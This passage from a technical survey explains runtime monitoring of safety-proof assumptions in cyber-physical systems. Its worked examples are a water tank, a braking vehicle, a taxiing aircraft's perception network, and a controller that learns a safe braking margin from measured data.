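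Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller chooses an inflow at least once every ε seconds. If the tank holds m litres and contains x, the model allows an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε, so the tank can't overflow before the next decision. Suppose m is 10, x is 9 and ε is 1 second. The controller chooses 0.2 litres per second, which is allowed. If the tank contains 9.2 litres a second later, the reading fits the model. If it contains 9.4, no run of the model could have produced that reading. Perhaps another pipe is leaking into the tank. The monitor raises the alarm while the tank still has room for 0.6 litres.

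A passed check covers the step that has just ended. The next step will also be safe if the plant keeps following the model, but the check does not show that it will. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, therefore treat bad commands and plant faults separately. A monitor can inspect a command before the actuators receive it and replace a bad one in time. A plant fault shows only in its physical effects. For plant faults, they prove that a fallback controller preserves safety if it takes over at the start of the step in which the fault appears. The monitor detects the fault only at the end of that step and, as they point out, "there is no way of reverting time", so the fallback cannot take over early enough to meet this condition.

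The theorem also assumes that the plant obeys the model once the fallback takes over. That is reasonable if the fault was a brief disturbance, but not if the brakes are weak. In their 2016 paper, Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a guarantee for the fallback requires a limit on how far the real motion can deviate from the model. Without one, the fallback is only a best effort. The 2018 version includes such a limit in the model by allowing the physical effect of a command to differ from the command by up to Δ, for example because the wheels slip. The monitor can check after each step whether the disturbance stayed within this bound, but the proof still has to assume that it will during the next step.

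*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that these monitors cover the whole model, not just the controller's choices. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extend the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the robot. Safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings match the model, which the monitors check during operation. The team tested the result on commercially available robots.

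### Combining confidence in several premises

Noisy sensors often make it impossible to tell for certain whether an assumption holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) instead estimate the probability that it does. They verify a system under explicit assumptions and split these into parts that a monitor can assess. Each monitor reports its confidence that one part holds. They adjust the monitors using recorded runs, so that a part reported at 80% confidence holds about 80% of the time. Then they combine these confidences. If safety needs two independent assumptions and the monitors report 90% and 80%, the combined confidence is the product, 72%.

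Low confidence is a useful warning only if broken assumptions usually lead to accidents. Ruchkin and colleagues express this with two numbers. Of the real runs that the model cannot reproduce, at most a share e₁ are safe. Of the runs that the model can reproduce but that break the assumptions, at most a share e₂ are safe. Their theorem states that

Pr(safe | the run falls outside the verified assumptions) ≤ e₁ + e₂.

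If e₁ is 0.05 and e₂ is 0.1, at least 85% of such runs end in a safety violation. The theorem therefore limits false alarms but does not make the system safer. The bound is also looser than necessary. Each run belongs to only one of the two groups, so if both shares refer to the same mix of runs, the larger of e₁ and e₂ is already a valid limit.

They tested the method on two simulated systems with neural controllers. In the first, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 110 steps. The proof covers the gentler of two possible slopes and a certain range of starting positions and sensor errors. In the second, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and there is a 33% chance that one of its fins sticks. In each case, one monitor estimates whether the vehicle's state is among those the proof covers, and another checks whether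 the last few observations fit the equations. The table shows how often each monitor would give a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than an unsafe one, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Monitor | Car, 2,002 runs (%) | Underwater vehicle, 194 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 70 | 80 |
| Equations only | 67 | 66 |
| Product of the two | 78 | 82 |
| Bayesian combination, fitted to joint data | 76 | 92 |

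When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time. Even a perfect monitor of the assumptions would therefore give some false alarms.

Overconfidence is more dangerous. At its worst confidence level, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems. Retuning the monitors to be more cautious removed this error for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

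### Monitoring a perception network

A monitor can also check a network's outputs without analysing the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, studied an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

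One approach leaves the network out of the model and lets its estimates take any value. An algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. In the coarsest version, with three positions and three headings, one right turn from the centre puts the aircraft near the right edge, pointing outwards. The monitor then accepts only estimates that make the controller steer left, and stops the system on any other.

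The resulting monitors are small. The coarsest has 7 states and comes from a model with 99, while the finest has 301 and comes from a model with 92,709, which took 82 seconds to process. The researchers measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images. In the version with published figures, the network placed the aircraft in the correct third of the taxiway in 96% of images from the middle, 60% from the right and 32% from the left. The monitors are also strict. The probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

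This monitor removes the need to trust the network, but the guarantee now depends on the model of the aircraft. If the nose wheel skids, the aircraft may leave the taxiway even though every estimate was on the permitted list.

Other monitors check the network's inputs. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed proving that a network behaves consistently within certain regions of its input space and triggering a fail-safe action outside them. For a drone collision-avoidance network, they found 125 regions within each of which the network provably gives the same advice. The fail-safe would also trigger on inputs that the network handles well but that fall outside the proven regions.

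Statistical detectors look for distribution shift, a difference between operating and training inputs. Ruchkin and colleagues object that such detectors are often not directly connected to the safety proof. An unusual image of a stop sign may or may not weaken a guarantee against collisions. Worn brakes leave the camera images unchanged, so a detector that examines only images would miss them.

The research agenda in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives each learned component a contract that lists its assumptions, which may include sensor quality, delays and distribution shift. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on a doubtful answer. Someone still has to work out how much distribution shift the safety proof can tolerate.

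### What the fallback needs

An alarm helps only if the system can respond to it. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller normally runs the machine and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor detects a problem. For the vehicle approaching the wall, the simpler controller would brake fully.

This fallback needs a certificate of its own, which depends on the brakes and on the room that remains. If the vehicle travels at speed v for τ seconds before the fallback acts, and the brakes then deliver b, the switch must begin while

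p ≥ vτ + v²/(2b).

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the vehicle needs 2.4 metres to stop if its brakes deliver 1 m/s² and 2.9 metres if they deliver 0.8 m/s².

A simpler fallback controller protects well against faults in the learned controller, which it doesn't share, but poorly against weak brakes, because both controllers use the same ones. A separate emergency brake would help, but the safety certificate would then depend on a new premise about that brake's strength.

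### An alarm that comes too late

In the earlier case, the brakes saturate at 0.8 m/s², but the certificate assumes 1 m/s². A filter with a very steep α has let the vehicle coast at 2 m/s to within 2 metres of the wall. Every measurement so far has matched the model, because no command has exceeded 0.8 m/s². The filter then commands full braking.

After t seconds, the model predicts a speed of 2 − t, but the true speed is 2 − 0.8t. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.01 m/s, the monitor must ignore differences of up to 0.02 m/s between the measured and predicted change in speed to avoid false alarms. The gap between the true and predicted speeds grows by 0.2 m/s every second. The alarm therefore comes after 0.1 seconds if the readings are exact, and after 0.2 seconds if their errors delay detection as long as possible.

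This is fast, but by then no command can prevent the crash. The vehicle hits the wall about 1.4 seconds after it began to brake, and more than a second after the monitor's warning. Even an instant alarm would have been too late, because the vehicle was already half a metre short of the distance these brakes need.

A gentler filter, with α(h) = h, starts to brake at 4 metres and never requires more than about 0.74 m/s² on this approach. The vehicle stops safely, but the monitor has no evidence of the fault until a faster approach requires harder braking.

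### Testing the brakes early

The obvious remedy is to test the brakes before they are needed. Suppose the vehicle brakes fully for 0.2 seconds while it is still 10 metres from the wall, and its measured speed falls by 0.16 m/s instead of the expected 0.2. With the same sensor errors, the true braking is between 0.7 and 0.9 m/s², so the controller can plan for 0.7. Braking for a full second would narrow the range to between 0.78 and 0.82, but it would slow the vehicle by 0.8 m/s.

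The test must begin while the vehicle could still stop even if its brakes are as weak as they might be. At 2 m/s, it must begin at least 2.5 metres away if the brakes are sure to deliver 0.8 m/s², or 4 metres away if they might deliver only 0.5 m/s². A safe test therefore requires assuming a minimum braking deceleration before measuring it. The result can also become outdated before the vehicle has to stop, for instance if the brakes overheat.

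### Starting cautiously and using the data

A controller can start with a pessimistic limit and relax it over many runs, instead of interrupting a journey with a test. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) analyses this approach for a vehicle that repeatedly drives towards a wall. Each run starts at distance D from the wall. The controller chooses the starting speed, brakes fully and takes a noisy measurement of the deceleration. If the brakes deliver a deceleration of θ, the highest safe starting speed is √(2Dθ).

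Using the average of the measurements as θ would be a mistake. The average is as likely to be too high as too low, so the controller's next run always has a 50% chance of overshooting. More data make the overshoot smaller but no less likely. By Saligrama's formula, the chance of at least one overshoot is 81% by the tenth run and 94% by the hundredth.

The safe version subtracts a margin that, with high probability, is large enough for all runs at once. In Saligrama's simulation, D is 1 metre, the true braking is 1 m/s², and the controller is given only a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for it. The measurements have a standard deviation of 0.3. The table applies the paper's formula to a case where the average measurement equals the true value.

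| Runs completed | Braking the controller plans for (m/s²) | Starting speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.37 |
| True value known | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The controller learns slowly because the margin allows a total risk of only about 1 in 25 million over 5,000 runs. No run overshot in 20,000 simulations of the whole series. The method works because full braking is both the safe action and the informative one, and the vehicle can repeat it from the same starting point.

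The guarantee also assumes that the brakes never change and that the lower limit of 0.5 m/s² is correct. If the brakes deliver only 0.4 m/s², the vehicle hits the wall at 0.45 m/s on its first run, before it has any data.

### Evidence before commitment

Saligrama's main result concerns systems in which gathering evidence uses up the safety margin. A controller commits when it first takes an action that leaves no safe way to continue under some model that is still plausible. The measurement produced by that action arrives too late to justify it. If the brakes might deliver only 0.8 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s commits if it doesn't brake fully with 2.5 metres left to stop. Braking hard with 2 metres left reveals the fault, but the vehicle committed half a metre earlier.

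The paper's simplest example is a device that may be healthy or worn. Each command u produces useful output, but if the device is worn, the command also uses up u² units of a limited heat allowance. Larger commands make it easier to tell the two conditions apart using a noisy sensor. The controller must stay within a worn device's heat allowance until it has strong evidence that the device is healthy.

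Saligrama measures evidence by the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the readings are if the device is healthy than if it is worn). With a heat allowance of 2 units and sensor noise of 1, a controller can collect at most 1 unit of evidence before committing, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. Keeping the risk of a wrong commitment to one in a million takes about 13.8 units. Waiting doesn't help, because small commands use less of the allowance but also provide less evidence. Over a long run, any controller that is safe for both conditions must lose at least about 18% of the extra output available to one that knew the device was healthy. A better estimator can't remove this loss, because the data don't contain the missing evidence.

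Changing the system can remove it. If the device cools by 0.1 units per round, the controller can repeat its experiments and could collect the 13.8 units after about 256 rounds.

Partial evidence can be useful too. In another of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components was faulty, and the controller could inspect one component per round for 36 rounds. It then had to protect every component it had not ruled out. On average, 3.6 components had not been ruled out, and the system achieved 39% of its maximum output over 1,000 rounds, compared with 16% when it treated all eight as possibly faulty.

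A different sensor can also help. If the controller can measure the remaining heat allowance directly, one small test command leaves a lasting difference between a healthy device and a worn one. Repeated readings then add evidence without using more of the allowance. Similarly, a brake-wear sensor might reveal weak brakes long before the vehicle needs to use them, provided someone has established how wear affects braking.
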